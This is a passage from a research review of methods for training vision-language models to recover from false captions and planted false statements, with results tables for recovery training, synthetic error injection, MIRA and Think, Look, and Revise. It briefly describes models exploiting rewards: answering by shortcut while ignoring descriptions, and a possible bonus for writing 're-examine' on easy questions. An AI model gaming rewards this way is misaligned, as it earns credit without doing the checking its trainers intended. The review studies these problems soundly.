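Scores on ordinary questions changed little, with differences across four general benchmarks ranging from −1.2 points for Qwen2-VL-2B to +0.9 for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The benefit was also small where distraction was already rare. On the questions from other datasets, the average distraction rate fell from 2.6% to 1.9%, or about 7 more correct answers per 1,000 questions that a model can answer from the image.

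It's unclear how much this training helps with false captions. Irrelevant captions mostly changed answers that a model was unsure of. The gap between the model's scores for the correct option and the highest-scoring wrong one, measured before adding the caption, predicted distraction with an AUROC of 0.87 on MoGround and 0.92 on the other datasets. But in tests by Zhao and colleagues, confidence was a much weaker predictor of whether a false caption would mislead a model. Training that protects uncertain answers from irrelevant text may therefore help less against text that directly contradicts a clear image.

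The tests also don't show whether the trained models still benefit from true captions. In training, visual questions came with either no caption or a false one, so a model could do well by ignoring captions whenever a question is about the image.

### Training on examples of recovery

Lyu and colleagues also used LoRA to train InternVL3.5-8B and MiMo-VL-7B to recover from false statements. Each training response began with a false statement, followed by a check against the image and the right answer. They trained a control version of each model on the same questions, but with responses that began with a true statement. For both versions, they excluded the inserted statement from the training objective, so the models weren't learning to write false statements.

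The examples came from one set of 750 questions and the tests from another. The table gives the share of capable-set questions each version answered correctly.

| | Before training | Control | Recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **InternVL3.5-8B** | | | |
| False statement | 61.1% | 69.6% | 88.4% |
| False statement after "Looking at the image" | 43.8% | 63.9% | 87.3% |
| True statement | 100% | 88.2% | 96.2% |
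| **MiMo-VL-7B** | | | |
| False statement | 70.3% | 58.8% | 85.2% |
| False statement after "Looking at the image" | 54.8% | 57.2% | 82.8% |
| True statement | 100% | 75.5% | 93.5% |

Recovery training worked almost as well when the false statement began with "Looking at the image", although none of the training examples had that wording. The models therefore learned more than a response to one sentence pattern. They also still answered well after true statements, whereas the check cue had led some models to treat true statements as doubtful.

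Ordinary training on true statements, the control, raised InternVL's recovery by 8.5 points, so the remaining 18.8 points of its improvement came from training on examples of recovery. MiMo's control version got worse, which makes the benefit of recovery training look larger by comparison.

Much of the difference from the control comes from unfinished responses. With a false statement, InternVL's control version failed to finish 135 of 750 responses, compared with 42 after recovery training. For MiMo, the numbers were 230 and 96. The next table leaves out unfinished responses and gives accuracy on all the questions, not just the capable set.

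| Accuracy in finished responses, false statement | InternVL: control | InternVL: recovery training | MiMo: control | MiMo: recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 49.8% | 70.5% | 49.3% | 78.7% |
| Charts | 81.2% | 87.7% | 94.8% | 94.4% |
| Mathematics | 91.1% | 92.3% | 93.9% | 93.8% |

When only finished responses are compared, the advantage of recovery training completely or nearly disappears on mathematics and, for MiMo, on charts. On photographs, it is still 21 points for InternVL and 29 for MiMo. The comparison is imperfect because unfinished responses may come from harder questions, but it suggests that recovery training improved visual checking mainly on photographs and elsewhere mostly helped the models finish their responses.

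The false statements about the photographs often use the word "blue". This is a possible weakness here too, because the models could have learned, in part, to doubt that word. A test with other false colours would show whether they did.

With nothing inserted, accuracy on ordinary photograph questions rose from 68.0% to 77.6% for InternVL and from 79.6% to 82.4% for MiMo. The control versions scored 71.2% and 83.2%, respectively.

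These results make it unlikely that the image encoder is the main obstacle on photographs. LoRA training on at most 750 questions could hardly have improved the models' vision much, yet it made them far better at using what they see to counter a false statement. Zhao and colleagues had less success with false thoughts, perhaps because reinforcement learning can only strengthen recoveries that the model already produces, whereas Lyu and colleagues supplied the recoveries.

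### Planted errors and a model's own errors

A model that has learned to correct planted errors may still miss its own. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) found this in text-only models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, tested on multiplying four-digit numbers and solving small Sudoku puzzles.

In 20% of the training solutions, the group inserted a wrong step and the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" before each of one to four correct steps. As in recovery training, the wrong steps didn't count towards the training objective. The group also trained a second version of each model only on correct solutions.

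The first version was then given unfinished solutions that ended in an error. Some of the errors were synthetic, and others came from the version trained only on correct solutions.

| | Synthetic errors | Errors a model really made |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, Sudoku: recognized | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication: recognized | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication: recognized | 100% | 78% |
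| Qwen2.5-Math, multiplication: corrected | 99% | 40% |

Overall accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for Qwen and Llama and not at all for Gemma.

Unrealistic synthetic errors don't seem to be the reason, at least in multiplication. The group took 100 real errors from each model and generated 10,000 synthetic errors at the same point in each solution. More than 95% of the real errors appeared among the synthetic ones. The group did no such check for Sudoku, where recognition fell the most.

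Wu and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't learn to correct the mistakes it tends to make in a particular context. If the model's own calculation went wrong, repeating it is likely to give the same result. This is consistent with their observation that when a model recognized an error but didn't correct it, it almost always wrote the same wrong step again.

The results of Lyu and colleagues don't contradict this, because they also come from planted errors. Their trained models recover from between 85% and 88% of false statements about images they can read. This result corresponds to the synthetic column in the table, and there is no equivalent yet for the real column.

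Researchers could test whether recovery training also helps models correct their own errors. They could let the recovery-trained and control models answer new questions freely, cut off each wrong response after its first false statement about the image, and have the model continue. They could then compare how often the models correct these statements with how often they correct similar statements planted on questions they can answer. If recovery training helped with both, the models would have learned a general habit of checking. If it helped only with planted statements, they would have learned to correct a kind of error that they seldom make themselves.

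There is some reason to expect better results with images than with arithmetic. Experiments by Fan and colleagues showed that VLMs can correct many of their own mistakes once the wrong reasoning is gone. The models Lyu and colleagues trained are also several times larger than those of Wu and colleagues.

### Rewarding explicit corrections

Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, combined planted errors with reinforcement learning and measured accuracy on ordinary benchmarks, where any errors are the model's own. Their main model was again Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The method builds on GRPO:

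1. The model describes the parts of an image that matter for a question.
2. GPT-5.4 changes some details of the description so that they are false. The group keeps the result only if a model without the image answers correctly from the original description and wrongly from the altered one.
3. The altered description goes at the start of the model's output, as if the model had written it.
4. In half of the responses to each question, a trigger such as "Wait, I may have misinterpreted the image" follows the description.

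Most of the text is therefore the model's own, which makes the errors a little more natural than those in a template. About a third of the training examples contained such a description. The reward for a response was

$$R = 0.4\,r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{acc}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{cor}}\,r_{\text{format}}\,r_{\text{acc}}$$

Here $r_{\text{format}}$ rewards the required format, $r_{\text{acc}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $r_{\text{cor}}$ is the share of the inserted errors that the response explicitly corrects. A correct answer in the required format receives a reward of 1.4 if it never mentions the errors and 1.6 if it corrects all of them. Unlike Zhao and colleagues' consistency reward, this one gives no bonus for repeating the inserted text.

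The next table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks with images as the group added each part of the method.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 50.2% |
| GRPO alone | 55.6% |
| With false descriptions | 55.1% |
| With false descriptions and triggers in half of the responses | 56.7% |
| With the correction reward as well (full MIRA) | 57.2% |

Yin and colleagues emphasise the gain of about 7 points over the untrained model, but GRPO alone accounts for 5.4 points and MIRA adds the other 1.6. On three other Qwen models, MIRA did better than GRPO in 11 of 12 comparisons and tied in the other, with gains of up to 3.1 points. The improvement is fairly consistent, but differences of this size could easily depend on the random seed.

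False descriptions didn't help without triggers. Yin and colleagues say the model tended to ignore the description and answer by a shortcut, which still earned the reward. Putting a trigger in every response was less effective (55.8%) than putting one in half of them, which lets GRPO compare responses that were prompted to reconsider with others that weren't.

Yin and colleagues also tried putting the false description in the user's prompt, with a warning that it might contain errors. They conclude that putting it in the model's own output works better, but the prompt version had no triggers. Without triggers, the prompt version averaged about 55.5% on the four benchmarks and the output version averaged 55.1%, so the triggers seem to have mattered more than the placement.

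Another test compared normal inputs with ones that began with a false description:

| | Before training | After MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on normal inputs | 43.5% | 68.7% |
| Accuracy with a false description | 19.5% | 50.7% |
| Responses to false descriptions that reconsidered the image | 27.4% | 43.0% |

Accuracy rose by 31 points on inputs with a false description and by 25 points on normal inputs, so much of the improvement may come from better reasoning in general. Testing a model trained with GRPO alone on the same inputs would show how much the false descriptions contributed.

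MIRA may also work partly because it makes easy questions harder, which has little to do with checking images. During ordinary GRPO, the model often answers an easy question correctly every time, so its responses all receive identical rewards and it learns nothing from them. A false description makes some of these responses fail, so the model can learn from the question again. Yin and colleagues found fewer questions with identical rewards under MIRA and consider this one reason why it works. Making the same questions harder in another way, such as blurring the images, would help separate this effect from practice at correcting false text.

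MIRA made the model reconsider more often on ordinary questions, sometimes wrongly. On MathVerse, the model reconsidered in 15.8% of responses with MIRA, up from 8.9% with GRPO, and false corrections rose from 12 to 42 out of 3,940. Accuracy still improved from 51.5% to 53.8%. On MathVista, false corrections fell from three to two out of 1,000.

Cheng, Goel and Bilen (2026), in *Think, Look, and Revise*, trained models to check the output of visual tools such as object detectors. A response earned an extra point if it contained the word "re-examine" and ended in the right answer, and lost a point if it contained the word but ended in the wrong one. The penalty discourages a model from writing that it will check when checking doesn't help, but the model can still earn the extra point by writing "re-examine" on an easy question where there is nothing to correct. Their 3-billion-parameter model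 averaged 67.9% across a range of visual benchmarks, against 66.8% for an earlier tool-using model of the same size. Those benchmarks contain no planted false text, so the gain doesn't show whether the model would resist a misleading caption.
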